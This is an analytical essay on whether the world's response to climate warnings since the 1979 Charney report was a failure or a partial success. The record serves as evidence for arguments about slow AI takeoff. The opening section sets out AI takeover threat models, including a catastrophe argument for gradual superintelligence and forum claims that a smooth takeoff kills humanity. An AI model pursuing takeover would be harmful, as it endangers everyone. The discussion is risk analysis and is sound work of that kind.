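# The response to climate warnings since 1979: failure or partial success, and what it implies for arguments about slow AI takeoff

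## The two readings of the climate record and the argument about slow AI takeoff

Governments have had scientific warnings of global warming for decades, including the Charney report, an early and influential one published in the United States in 1979. Societies' response to those warnings has become an example in a debate about artificial intelligence. Some people think that if very powerful AI arrives gradually, governments and companies will see the danger coming and deal with it. Others answer that the world saw climate change coming too, and wasted the time. The example is disputed because emissions have fallen in many rich countries, clean energy has become cheap, and the warming that analysts project for 2100 has dropped from about 4°C to under 3°C.

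### What "slow takeoff" means

Writers on AI risk use "takeoff" to mean the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, and they have long disagreed about how abrupt it will be. In a 2018 essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world economic output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The world economy now grows by about 3% a year, a rate that doubles it in a little over twenty years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. The four-year period must end before the one-year period begins, because any year in which output doubles also lies inside some four-year period in which output doubled, and the test would otherwise rule nothing out.

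Christiano expects a slow takeoff because developers work to make AI useful, so its usefulness should improve gradually. He argues that a slightly worse system will come before any incredibly powerful one and will already have changed the world. Believers in fast takeoff reply that a small change in design can have a huge effect. They point out that chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have but far less than a tenth of the human impact. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers select AI systems for it. The climate analogy applies only if Christiano is roughly right, because a sudden takeoff would leave no time to act on warnings.

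A takeoff can count as slow and still take only five years, as in a simple model from a discussion under the forum post *A slow takeoff might still look fast*. Suppose AI can fully replace human work, human output stays at 100 units a year, and AI output triples every year, going from about 1 unit to 4, 11, 33, 100 and then 300. Total output almost doubles over the first four years, from 101 to 200, then doubles in the fifth. With a little growth in human output, this meets the test for slow takeoff, although AI output has gone from 1% of human output to three times human output in five years. The period from the Charney report to the end of 2026 is more than nine times as long.

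### The slow-takeoff argument

Christiano did not treat slow takeoff as safe. The 2018 essay grants that policymakers would have time to understand AI and researchers would have time to try out approaches to safety, but adds that the whole process would last only a few years and that people could easily fail unless they prepared. The slow-takeoff argument builds on that worry. Its premises are roughly these:

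1. Very powerful AI could cause a catastrophe, and it will not be safe unless people make it safe.
2. Takeoff will be slow. Weaker but visibly transformative systems will come first, and they will give years of warning.
3. Avoiding the catastrophe takes costly joint action during those years, while each company and each state gains by pressing ahead.
4. **Societies given a long warning do not correct course in time.**

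The conclusion is that AI could still bring catastrophe under slow takeoff. Climate change is meant to support premise 4.

The other premises are also disputed. On premise 3, some writers think slow takeoff is worse in certain respects because it gives several developers time to reach similar abilities, so a cautious developer has to compete with incautious ones. *Nice-ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* makes a related argument against people who expect to muddle through. It holds, with moderate confidence, that a smooth takeoff without near-perfect safeguards ends in a world that ordinary twentieth-century people would find terrible.

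Optimists usually argue hardest over premise 4. In the dialogue *People will try to make ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Bob, who speaks for the optimists, argues that an AI would need frightening abilities before it could take over, that small catastrophes will come before large ones, and that people will coordinate because nobody wants to die. His opponent, Alice, rejects all of this and cites historical cases, including climate change. A single case cannot establish a general claim about societies, but it can shift one's confidence in the claim if it happened the way people say it did.

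### The failure reading and the partial-success reading

On the failure reading, the world largely wasted the climate warnings. Stoddard, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Three Decades of Climate Mitigation*, point out that after thirty years of treaties and summits, annual carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions were 60% above their 1990 level. They argue that governments could have averted much of the warming that is now locked in if they had begun moderate cuts around 1990.

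On the partial-success reading, the warnings led to action that was late and incomplete but has reduced future warming. *Three Decades of Climate Mitigation Policy* (Hoppe, Hinder et al., 2023) reviews more than 320 papers, most of which measured what climate policies did once they were in force. It estimates that by 2020 policy was keeping emissions 2 to 7 billion tonnes a year below what they would have been without it, a reduction equal to 4–15% of that year's total.

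The two groups are not arguing about the data. Hoppe and colleagues say that Stoddard's group was right about the global curve and that the underlying facts had not changed since. They also conclude that climate efforts need a huge expansion. A single abstract can support both readings. In *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that CO2 emissions from fossil fuels and industry rose by 0.7% in 2025 and that clean electricity avoided 10.3 billion tonnes of CO2 in the same year.

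Stoddard and colleagues observe that people released more fossil CO2 between 1990 and 2019 (872 billion tonnes) than in the 240 years before 1990 (804 billion). This comparison leaves out emissions from clearing land, which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, also counts. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* puts net human CO2 emissions from 1850 to 2019 at 2,400 billion tonnes, with 58% of them before 1990. So a little over two-fifths of the total, still a large share for thirty years, came after the IPCC's first report.

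### Why slower growth in emissions still means more warming

Warming is nearly proportional to the total CO2 that people have ever emitted. The IPCC's best estimate is 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. CO2 therefore keeps pushing the temperature up until net emissions (what people release minus what they deliberately remove) reach zero. Much confusion about the climate record comes from mixing up the CO2 that people emit in a year with the CO2 that has built up.

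A small calculation gives a feel for this. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), in which Australia's national science agency summarises the yearly accounts of the world's CO2, puts total emissions in 2026 at 43.3 billion tonnes. Total emissions grew by 0.3% a year over the last decade and by 1.7% a year in the decade before. Starting from the 2026 level, here are three courses that emissions might take over 25 years, with the IPCC's best estimate applied to each:

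| Course of emissions | CO2 added in 25 years | Warming added |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 1.7% a year | 1,335 billion tonnes | 0.60°C |
| Growth of 0.3% a year | 1,120 billion tonnes | 0.51°C |
| Straight-line fall to zero | 540 billion tonnes | 0.24°C |

Slowing the growth of emissions from 1.7% to 0.3% is a real change in the trend, and it avoids about a tenth of a degree of warming over 25 years. The temperature still rises by half a degree. Defenders of the partial-success reading will look at the gap between the top two rows, which widens over longer periods, while defenders of the failure reading will look at the gap between the bottom two.

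The table covers only CO2, but temperature also depends on other gases and on aerosols, fine airborne particles that cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Forster and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, estimate that human activity had warmed the planet by 1.37°C by 2025 and was adding 0.27°C per decade, matching the highest rate on record. They attribute this pace to record greenhouse gas emissions and weaker cooling from aerosols. They also see evidence that growth in CO2 emissions is slowing, which is consistent with record emissions because the total is still rising.

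### Scenarios and borders

Because temperature responds to cumulative emissions, analysts judge climate policy by using scenarios to look ahead. A *baseline scenario* projects emissions assuming no climate policy, or no new policy after a given date. A *current-policy projection* estimates warming by 2100 if existing policies continue and governments take no further action on their pledges. The difference in projected warming between the two is one common measure of progress.

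How large that distance looks depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Carbon Brief's *IPCC wraps up its most in-depth assessment of climate change* describes the scenarios in the IPCC's latest assessment. CO2 emissions roughly double by 2050 in the very high scenario (SSP5-8.5), double by 2100 in the high one (SSP3-7.0), and stay near current levels until the middle of the century in the intermediate one. Today's nearly flat emissions are a great achievement if the world was heading for a doubling by 2050, but if it was never going to burn that much coal, part of the apparent progress comes from a forecast that was too high.

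Comparing countries also requires deciding where to count the emissions from traded goods. *Territorial emissions* are the greenhouse gases released within a country's borders. *Consumption-based emissions* are a country's territorial emissions plus those from producing its imports, minus those from producing its exports. If a steelworks in China makes a beam for a building in Germany, the territorial count assigns the furnace's CO2 to China and the consumption count assigns it to Germany. A country that closes its steelworks and buys steel abroad can therefore lower its territorial emissions without lowering global emissions. Both counts give the same world total, because every export is another country's import.

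### Three yardsticks

People who agree on the facts can still judge the climate response against the goal governments set, what emissions would otherwise have been, or what was possible.

The record is poor when measured against governments' official goal. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, they pledged to hold warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. CSIRO reports that for an even chance of staying within 1.5°C, the world can emit another 150 billion tonnes of CO2, which is less than four years of emissions at the 2026 rate. For 2°C, the figure is 1,035 billion tonnes, or 24 years. But official goals are an awkward standard. Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal (2003), in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*, advise against scoring a treaty by its own obligations, because those obligations come from the same negotiations being assessed. A government that promises a lot can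 miss its target and still cut emissions much more than one that keeps a modest promise with hardly any effort.

Hoppe's group compares climate policy's results with what would have been expected without it, and finds that policy achieved something. Stoddard's group judges the results mainly against the goal and what was possible, and finds a failure. Hovi and colleagues separate the questions behind these verdicts, which are whether an agreement made a difference and whether it solved the problem. An agreement can do the first without doing the second.

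Political scientists have also tried to put both comparisons into one number. Sprinz, in *Effectiveness*, sets out the method. Let *N* be emissions with no policy, *A* actual emissions and *B* emissions under the best policy that was collectively achievable. The score is then

(*N* − *A*) / (*N* − *B*),

which is 0 if policy changed nothing and 1 if it did all that it could. Take actual greenhouse gas emissions in 2020 as 50 billion tonnes, near the total that Hoppe's percentages imply. Their estimate then puts *N* between 52 and 57. Nobody knows *B*, so try two invented values. If the best achievable level was 40 billion tonnes, the score lies between 0.17 and 0.41. If it was 25 billion, the score lies between 0.07 and 0.22. The climate record is identical in all four cases.

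The political scientist Oran Young has objected to this method because he thinks people will never agree on what the optimum is. One person will place it at the point where cutting another tonne of emissions costs more than it is worth, and another will place it at some threshold of danger. Young also doubts that anyone can reliably estimate what would have happened without the treaty, since population, technology and the economy would have kept changing too. Hovi and colleagues accept part of this and reply that every theory in political science leaves things out. That seems a fair defence of attempting the calculation, but it is also a reason not to treat the result as precise to two decimal places.

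### Why every score needs a counterfactual

A *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the thing one is judging. Judging climate policy requires one because emissions also change for other reasons. CSIRO expects fossil CO2 emissions to fall by 0.4% in 2026. Solar and wind power contributed to that, but so did a drop in oil use that probably reflects the energy shock after the conflict with Iran. Crediting the whole fall to climate policy would therefore overstate the policy's effect. Looking only at whether emissions rise or fall can also understate it, since emissions can rise in a year when policy is holding them well below where they would have been.

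Hoppe and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to estimate what emissions would have been without climate policy. Fuel prices, the financial crisis and the pandemic also affected emissions, and journals may prefer to publish studies that find an effect. The researchers found only one earlier estimate for the whole world, a saving of 5.9 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2016. Their own figure for wind and solar power, 1.3 to 2.5 billion tonnes a year, assumes that policy caused 70% of the growth in capacity. They call that share justifiable given the evidence, and it probably is. Their final range is wide, at 2 to 7 billion tonnes.

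A world without climate policy also differs from a world without climate warnings. Hoppe's review counts any measure whose primary or secondary aim is to cut emissions or influence what drives them, including efficiency rules that a government might have wanted anyway to save fuel. The review also notes that the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, avoided greenhouse gas emissions as a side effect. Premise 4 of the slow-takeoff argument is about how people respond to warnings. Testing it requires knowing how much of the emissions saving came about because somebody listened to climate scientists, and an estimate of what policy achieved only partly answers that.

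## 1979 to 1988: what the Charney report warned of and how governments took it

Whether governments wasted the early climate warnings depends partly on what scientists had told them. In July 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences gathered nine scientists for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, under the meteorologist Jule Charney. The White House science office wanted to know how far it could trust earlier studies that predicted warming from CO2. *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, the group's report, addressed only how well anyone could project the change in climate if they knew how atmospheric CO2 would rise over time. The scientists did not think themselves competent to forecast how much fuel people would burn, and they left the effects on society to others.

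### How the panel arrived at 3°C

The panel estimated that doubling the CO2 in the air would eventually warm the Earth's surface by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The reasoning starts from an energy balance. CO2 absorbs heat that the surface would otherwise radiate to space, and a doubling traps about 4 extra watts per square metre. The planet then warms until it radiates the excess away. If Δ*Q* is the extra heating and *λ* is the additional heat that the Earth sheds for each degree of warming, the final warming is

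Δ*T* = Δ*Q* / *λ*.

If only the temperature changed, *λ* would be about 4 watts per square metre per degree, and doubled CO2 would bring 1°C of warming. But warmer air holds more water vapour, a powerful greenhouse gas. This feedback roughly halves *λ*, which raises the warming to 2°C. Melting snow and ice also uncover darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight, which lowers *λ* to about 1.7 and raises the warming to 2.4°C. The panel thought its estimate of *λ* could be off by 0.8 in either direction, which gives a range of 1.6°C to 4.5°C.

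The panel relied more on three-dimensional computer models of the atmosphere for its headline figure. It had three sets of results from Syukuro Manabe's group at a government laboratory in Princeton and two from James Hansen's group at NASA, and only one of the five had been published. The average warming in these results ranged from 2°C to 3.9°C. The panel judged that Manabe's models probably understated some feedbacks and that Hansen's overstated them. It therefore took 2°C from Manabe's results as a lower bound and 3.5°C from the more realistic of Hansen's as an upper bound, then widened the range by half a degree at the bottom and a full degree at the top, where high clouds were the main worry. Charney and colleagues called these bounds "at best informed guesses". They were more confident that the warming would not be negligible, because they had looked for overlooked effects that could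 cancel it and found none.

### The delay in the ocean

The Charney report's most important finding for the use of warning time was that the ocean could delay warming by decades without reducing it in the end. Over more than half of the ocean's area, winds drive surface water down into a much larger layer, so over several decades the ocean can absorb nearly ten times as much heat as its top 70 metres or so alone. The panel therefore suspected that modellers were wrong to assume, as they usually did, that heat passes quickly into the top layer and very slowly into the water below. Under that assumption, air temperature would catch up with a rise in CO2 within about a decade.

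The panel wrote that because warming lags behind the rise in CO2, people might get no warning until the air held enough CO2 to make an appreciable change of climate inevitable. By "warning" it meant a detectable rise in temperature. Waiting for measurements to confirm the warming was therefore a bad plan, because by then more would already be on its way.

The bluntest sentence in the report is in the foreword, where the meteorologist Verner Suomi, who chaired the Academy's Climate Research Board, wrote, "A wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late." That is a fair inference from the ocean delay. But neither Suomi nor the panel proposed a limit on emissions, gave advice about coal, or recommended any other policy. The panel added that nobody could yet project the regional changes that would determine the harm to society.

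### A warning prompted by plans for coal

When the report came out, the US government wanted the country to burn much more coal. An oil embargo earlier in the decade had made Americans afraid of relying on imported fuel, and the Three Mile Island reactor accident in March 1979 had set back nuclear power. In July President Jimmy Carter proposed an $88 billion programme to make liquid fuel from coal and shale. In a 1980 article on coal and ecology, the deputy head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote that the administration's policy was to burn three times more coal by 1995. The article did not mention CO2.

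*Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel, 2010) traces the Charney study to this programme. The geophysicist Gordon MacDonald attacked synthetic fuels in the *Washington Post*. Senator Abraham Ribicoff, whom the West German chancellor had recently warned about CO2, saw the article and asked the Academy for guidance.

MacDonald had just led a study for JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, mostly on defence. In *The Long Term Impact of Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide on Climate*, MacDonald, Abarbanel and colleagues (1979) calculated that producing the same amount of energy would release 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon from natural gas, 2 billion from oil, 2.5 billion from coal and 3 to 4 billion from synthetic fuel made from coal. They expected a doubling of CO2 to warm the planet by 2–3°C on average and the poles by far more.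 They also warned that the West Antarctic ice sheet might disintegrate and that its complete melting would raise the sea by 5 metres.

Even so, the JASON group did not call for cuts. As Nierenberg and colleagues quote it, the group thought too much was still unknown and concluded that "now is not the proper moment to undertake far-reaching actions". It asked for comprehensive research and for policymakers' continued attention to a change it thought was at least fifty years away.

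Officials in Washington treated CO2 largely as a threat to the energy bill. In April 1980 Frank Press, Carter's science adviser, read another White House office's draft report on CO2 and said that spreading alarm over such speculative hazards was "a serious disservice to the public". The office revised the report and did not publish it until January 1981. Some scientists were uneasy too. Suomi's own board complained that the Academy had organised the Charney study by "hurried and irregular procedures" and that outsiders were mistaking the study for the board's official position.

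Carter signed the Energy Security Act in June 1980. The act created a corporation to help produce 2 million barrels of synthetic fuel a day by 1992, and it also ordered the Academy to study the effects of CO2 from such fuels.

### *Changing Climate*

The Academy gave the inquiry to a committee under William Nierenberg, a physicist who directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography and had worked on the JASON study. Money was slow to arrive, and most of the work stopped for nearly a year. The committee published *Changing Climate*, a report of almost 500 pages, in October 1983.

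Most of its chapters made the problem look less urgent. The economists William Nordhaus and Gary Yohe expected CO2 to reach 600 parts per million (ppm), roughly double the pre-industrial level, in about 2070. Earlier studies had extrapolated growth in fossil fuel use of 4.3% a year and put the date at 2035. The oceanographer Roger Revelle forecast that sea level would rise about 70 centimetres over a hundred years, at most half of previous estimates.

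Another group looked for the effect of CO2 in the temperature record and could not confirm one. It inferred that the warming from doubled CO2 might lie in the lower half of Charney's range. The group rightly attached conditions to this inference, because the ocean delay was a reason to expect a faint signal even if the eventual warming was large. The IPCC's 2007 assessment, which drew on models as well as observations, put the most likely value at 3°C.

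In his preface, William Nierenberg asked for "concern, but not panic". The committee wanted much more research, including into alternative fuels, and recommended no early change in energy policy. Its members had agreed at a meeting in March 1982 that even talk of cutting emissions was premature.

The EPA had published a more alarming report two days before *Changing Climate* came out. It forecast 2°C of warming by about 2040 and more than 5°C by 2100, and could not find a workable remedy either. The EPA calculated that a complete ban on coal and shale oil from 2000 would reduce the 5°C to 3.5°C, but judged such a ban economically and politically impossible. It therefore recommended research into living with a warmer climate. The Reagan administration used *Changing Climate* to argue that the EPA had exaggerated.

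### The dispute over whether there was a consensus to ignore

In 2008 the historians Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell argued that by 1980 scientists had been moving towards a consensus that society should limit CO2. They said that William Nierenberg, who chaired the committee behind *Changing Climate*, then wrote the report's summary to play down the physical scientists' concerns and favour the economists' calmer view. If they are right, governments had expert backing for action, and a sympathetic chairman helped them ignore it.

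Nierenberg and colleagues reject this account. Nicolas Nierenberg is William Nierenberg's son and so has an interest in the matter, but the reply rests on minutes and letters that other historians can check. These show that the Academy's board picked William Nierenberg to lead its CO2 panel a year before Ronald Reagan's election, so his later role in Reagan's transition team cannot explain the choice. The panel included economists because Congress had asked for a study of economic and social effects. The committee's assistant, Jesse Ausubel, wrote the summary with some editing by the chairman. All but two of the outside reviewers thought the draft well balanced. Of those two, one wanted the committee to dampen extreme fears, and the other wanted it to stress the dangers and promote nuclear power.

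The archive has gaps, including the exact draft that the reviewers read, so nobody can tell how far their comments changed it. But the reply is convincing on the main point. The JASON group, Charney's panel, the committee behind *Changing Climate* and the EPA's authors disagreed about how bad the warming would be, but none asked for prompt cuts in fossil fuel use. The historian Spencer Weart, whom Nierenberg and colleagues quote, likewise concluded that nobody of consequence was proposing to regulate CO2.

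Part of the 2008 argument holds, because experts were coming to agree on the science. Nierenberg and colleagues accept that by 1980 most experts expected rising CO2 to warm the planet significantly. MacDonald and the ecologist George Woodwell had also specifically urged the government to reconsider synthetic fuels.

The Academy had also come close to naming a remedy before Charney's panel met. The *Overview and Recommendations* of its 1977 study *Energy and Climate* stated that if further work confirmed the danger, it might be necessary to reverse the trend in fossil fuel use. Two years later, Suomi wrote that Charney's panel had generally reaffirmed the earlier studies. By the 1977 study's standard, this strengthened the case for reversing the trend, but Carter's energy plan went in the opposite direction.

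### What it would mean to waste such a warning

Between 1979 and 1988, experts asked mainly for research, so governments hardly wasted the experts' warnings by refusing their requests. The US government paid for some of the research, but late.

A more demanding test is whether people used the time to put themselves in a better position. In 1980 an Academy panel under the economist Thomas Schelling admitted that it could not yet answer most of the policy questions, but added, "We believe we can learn faster than the problem can develop." The ocean's delaying effect on warming made that less likely, because anyone relying on temperature records would learn slowly. Hansen did not tell the US Senate that the warming had become detectable until 1988, nine years after Charney's panel had used his models. Anyone could have learned faster from theory, and Exxon's own scientists were using it to project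 the warming by the early 1980s.

Fossil fuel emissions during those nine years directly added little warming. The world released about 20 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, or some 180 billion tonnes in total, which adds roughly 0.08°C at the IPCC's best estimate of warming per tonne. Governments could also have used the time to develop better alternatives to coal and oil, and here the case for calling the response a failure is stronger. *Changing Climate* had recommended research into such alternatives, yet US federal spending on solar research fell steeply in the 1980s.

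The decade is therefore imperfect evidence that societies given a long warning do not correct course. Governments had good reason to expect danger, but their advisers had not told them what correcting course would involve. Governments did not defy the Charney report, but they did much less than a cautious reader of it might have done.

### The report's dates and what happened

The panel estimated that CO2 would double by about 2030 if fossil fuel use kept growing by about 4% a year. At 2% a year the doubling would come 15 to 20 years later, and at constant use well into the twenty-second century. From 1979 to 2026, growth of 4% a year would multiply emissions by 6.3, and growth of 2% would multiply them by 2.5.

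Converting these to tonnes relies on the estimate by MacDonald and colleagues that the world released 5.54 billion tonnes of carbon from fuels in 1978, or about 20 billion tonnes of CO2. The conversion also assumes, as was customary in 1979, that half of the CO2 stays in the air. Charney and colleagues give the starting concentration as 334 ppm.

| Fossil fuel use after 1979 | CO2 emitted in 2026 | CO2 in the air in 2026 |
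|---|---|---|
| Growth of 4% a year | 126 billion tonnes | about 510 ppm |
| Growth of 2% a year | 51 billion tonnes | about 435 ppm |
| No growth | 20 billion tonnes | about 395 ppm |
| What happened | about 38 billion tonnes | a little under 430 ppm |

Fossil fuel emissions have nearly doubled since 1979, growing by about 1.4% a year. That is far below the 4% case and clearly below the 2% case. The CO2 concentration looks less encouraging, as it is close to the 2% case. It reflects total emissions since 1979, which differ less between the cases than the latest year's emissions do. Clearing land, which the first three rows leave out, has also added CO2.

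The panel did not specify whether it meant double the 1979 level or double the pre-industrial level, which it put at about 290 ppm. Its dates fit the pre-industrial level better. Under the table's assumptions, with growth of 4% a year, CO2 reaches double the pre-industrial level (580 ppm) in about 2033 and double the 1979 level (668 ppm) in about 2040. By either definition, CO2 has not doubled and will not double by 2030.

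The gap between 510 ppm and today's level corresponds to about 0.7°C of eventual warming if each doubling brings 3°C. That gap can't be credited to the warnings, because the 4% case extended the post-war trend and was never a forecast of what would happen without them. Charney's panel noted that growth at that rate had ended a few years earlier. MacDonald and colleagues calculated that 4.3% growth would bring emissions to 14.4 billion tonnes of carbon in 2000, compared with an actual figure of about 7 billion. They thought such projections were probably upper limits, because they expected energy use to grow more slowly in industrial countries and other fuels to spread.

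Much of the early slowdown in emissions came from expensive oil. Prices rose sharply in 1973–74 and again in 1979–80, so drivers bought smaller cars, factories wasted less fuel and power companies burned less oil. France built nuclear reactors to reduce its dependence on imported fuel. A deep recession followed the second price rise, and global fossil emissions fell for several years in the early 1980s, although no major government had a policy to limit CO2. Carter's synthetic fuel programme, which had alarmed MacDonald, had effectively ended by the time *Changing Climate* appeared, because oil prices had begun to fall and fuel made from coal could not compete.

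## 1988 to 2015: treaties are signed while global emissions keep rising

On 23 June 1988, during a severe American drought, James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99% certain the recent warming was not a natural fluctuation. Several climate scientists thought this premature, and Syukuro Manabe, who testified at the same hearing, did not go so far. That same month, scientists and officials at a conference in Toronto recommended that the world cut its CO2 emissions to 20% below the 1988 level by 2005. Charney's panel and its successors had avoided proposing a target. The Toronto recommendation was not binding, and by 2005 fossil CO2 emissions were about a third above the 1988 level.

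The case that the response failed is much stronger after 1988. Governments in the early 1980s could say that their advisers had never asked for emissions cuts. After 1988 they had been asked, and they soon signed treaties that accepted the request in principle.

### From the first IPCC report to the 1992 convention

The IPCC's first report came out in 1990. Its scientists were certain that human emissions would warm the planet, but they expected unequivocal proof in the temperature record to take a decade or more. They calculated that keeping CO2 at its 1990 concentration would require cutting emissions immediately by more than 60%. Instead, annual emissions in 2018 were about 60% above the 1990 level. Stoddard and colleagues find only two notable interruptions in the rise, the recession after the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic of 2020.

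In 1992 governments signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, promising to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that would avoid dangerous interference with the climate. They did not define that level. Industrialised countries were to take the lead and aim to return their emissions to the 1990 level by 2000, but the United States had insisted that this aim stay voluntary. These countries had only to adopt policies and report periodically, according to *The Kyoto Protocol*, a page by the convention's secretariat. Their combined emissions were lower in 2000 than in 1990, mainly because heavy industry had collapsed in the former Soviet bloc. American emissions rose by about 14% over the same period.

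### Kyoto and the American refusal

At Kyoto in December 1997, industrialised countries agreed to the first legally binding limits on greenhouse gases. They were to cut their emissions to an average of 5.2% below the 1990 level in 2008–2012. Developing countries, including China and India, had no targets.

In July 1997, before the Kyoto Protocol was adopted, the US Senate voted 95–0 against any treaty that bound America and spared developing countries. President Bill Clinton's administration signed the protocol but never asked the Senate to ratify it, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Emissions per person supported the case for exempting developing countries. Between 1990 and 2018, by Stoddard's figures, the average person in a developed country was responsible for 11.3 tonnes of CO2 a year, against 3.0 tonnes in developing countries and 0.3 in the least developed. But the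 exemption also left China, the fastest-growing large source of CO2, outside the limits. China's emissions rose from 3.57 billion tonnes in 1997 to 5.88 billion in 2005, according to The National's *A quarter of a century on, what did the Kyoto Protocol achieve?* (2022), and overtook America's in 2006.

Kyoto could take effect only if the ratifying countries included enough of the industrialised world's emissions. Without the United States, Russia had to ratify, which it did in late 2004. The protocol came into force in February 2005, more than seven years after the conference.

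The targets were also easier than they sounded. The baseline year, 1990, came just before the Soviet economy collapsed, so Russia and several neighbours were far below their limits from the start. *Climate-Change Pledges, Actions and Outcomes* (de Silva and Tenreyro, 2021) compares the targets of thirty countries with their 2005 emissions. Together, the targets allowed a 7% rise from that level, but without Russia they required a 5.5% cut. The thirty countries emitted 8.9 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2012, well under their combined limit of 10.1 billion. Every country whose target allowed a rise met it, except Croatia, but only a few of those that had to cut from the 2005 level met theirs.

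Stoddard's group nevertheless reports full legal compliance with Kyoto. Both findings can be true, because countries could meet their targets partly by paying for cuts elsewhere. Canada, which was well over its limit, left the treaty. Governments then agreed on a second round of targets for 2013 to 2020, but ratified them so slowly that they came into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period they covered.

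Harvard's *Kyoto protocol and Paris agreement*, a set of course notes, puts the rise in global emissions between 1997 and 2012 at 44%.

### Copenhagen and Paris

In December 2009 governments met in Copenhagen but failed to agree on a successor to Kyoto. A small group of leaders, including those of the United States and China, drafted a short political accord in the final hours, and the full conference took note of it without adopting it. The accord, which was not legally binding, named 2°C as the limit for warming and invited each country to set its own emissions goal for 2020. De Silva and Tenreyro found that 21 countries had reached their goals by 2018 and 35 had not, and that most of the 21 had promised only to limit the growth of their emissions.

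The Paris Agreement of 2015 put Copenhagen's system of national pledges into a treaty. Each country must submit a pledge, report on its progress and submit a new pledge every five years, but it decides what to pledge and faces no penalty for falling short. Stoddard and colleagues consider this clearly weaker than what developed countries had owed under Kyoto. They also point out that the agreement never mentions reducing fossil fuel use, which they blame on lobbying by fossil fuel interests.

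The figures in this table come from de Silva and Tenreyro and cover only the unconditional national promises that the two economists could quantify.

| Agreement | Binding targets | Share of world greenhouse gas emissions | Promised change from the starting year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto (from 2005, for 2012) | Yes | 23% | 7% rise |
| Copenhagen (from 2010, for 2020) | No | 75% | 4% cut |
| Paris (from 2014, for 2030) | No | 83% | 7% cut |

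Governments brought more countries into climate agreements by making the commitments less legally binding, and the promised cuts stayed small throughout. Fossil CO2 emissions rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990, when the IPCC published its first report, to 24 billion in 1997, 32 billion in 2009 and more than 35 billion in 2015, when the Paris Agreement was adopted. The total increase was about 55%.

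### How much CO2 came after the warnings

Of all the fossil CO2 that people have ever released, about 70% dates from after the Charney report in 1979, and about 58% has been released since 1990. Both estimates start from Stoddard's totals, which rest on the Global Carbon Project's yearly accounts and stop in 2019, and add roughly 260 billion tonnes for 2020 to 2026. The 70% figure also counts the 1980s, when emissions came to about 200 billion tonnes.

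A rough calculation can test Stoddard's claim that moderate cuts from around 1990 could have averted "much" of the warming now locked in. Toronto's target implied cuts of about 1.3% a year. The table below compares actual emissions with a freeze at the 1990 level and with cuts at that rate from 1990, using the IPCC's best estimate of warming per tonne to convert emissions into warming.

| Course of fossil CO2 emissions | Total, 1990–2026 | Warming added | Emissions in 2026 |
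|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1,130 billion tonnes | 0.51°C | 38 billion tonnes |
| Freeze at the 1990 level | 840 billion tonnes | 0.38°C | 23 billion tonnes |
| Cuts of 1.3% a year | 670 billion tonnes | 0.30°C | 14 billion tonnes |

Cuts at Toronto's pace would have avoided about 0.2°C of warming so far, which is less than the word "much" suggests, but the last column supports Stoddard's group better. A world that emits 14 billion tonnes a year is far closer to zero emissions than one that emits 38 billion, so most of the benefit would still lie ahead. The calculation does not account for whether poor countries could have grown richer on such a path with the technology of the 1990s.

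### Two explanations of the failure

Stoddard's review looks for the causes of rising emissions in nine areas, from diplomacy and the fossil fuel industry to economic modelling, inequality and everyday habits. Its 23 authors conclude that power is the common factor. They argue that governments and companies with a stake in fossil fuels shape what negotiators may discuss, and that economists and modellers then work within those limits and make them look like objective constraints. They also argue that schools and universities do little to help people picture a good life without fossil fuels.

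An explanation this broad is hard to test. The review gave priority to contributors who could criticise orthodox views, and it acknowledges that different threads emerged each time its nine topics were regrouped. It also cannot show how much lower emissions would have been if, for example, oil companies had lobbied less.

The review's account of the negotiations is more specific and more convincing. Countries never agreed on voting rules for the convention, so decisions need consensus, which gives a few oil exporters great leverage. The United States, under presidents of both parties, worked to erase the distinction between rich and poor countries' duties. The European Union claimed to lead but did not reliably provide the money it had promised. Because rich countries failed to go first, poorer ones became distrustful and had little reason to act. Organised attacks on climate science, which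 the review traces to at least 1989 in the United States, made all this worse. The underlying problem was a mismatch of incentives, since the people who emit most are often the least exposed to the damage. The review cites research that attributes as much as half of all emissions since 1990 to the richest tenth of humanity.

In *Losing Earth* (2018), an article that filled an issue of the *New York Times Magazine*, Nathaniel Rich blames human nature for the failure to act on climate change between 1979 and 1989, in particular people's unwillingness to make sacrifices now for later generations. Rich follows Hansen and the environmental lobbyist Rafe Pomerance through those years and argues that the world came very close to a binding treaty. The story ends in November 1989 at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, where ministers from more than sixty countries discussed freezing CO2 emissions. The United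 States, supported by Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union, kept a firm target out of the final declaration. Rich argues that neither the oil industry nor the Republican Party can explain the failure, because industry had not yet mobilised and many Republicans wanted action.

Critics, including historians, replied that Rich had excused the people responsible. The Reagan administration was hostile to environmental regulation, and John Sununu, President George H. W. Bush's Republican chief of staff, stopped American delegates from accepting a target at Noordwijk. The critics also objected to treating the decisions of a few American officials as evidence about humanity as a whole.

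Rich has a point about timing, because an organised campaign that grew rapidly from around 1989 cannot explain much of what happened before. But his claim that the world came close to acting does not fit the record of the early 1980s, when even the scientists issuing warnings did not ask for prompt cuts. The Noordwijk conference is also weak evidence about human nature, since many of the governments there were ready to accept a freeze on emissions.

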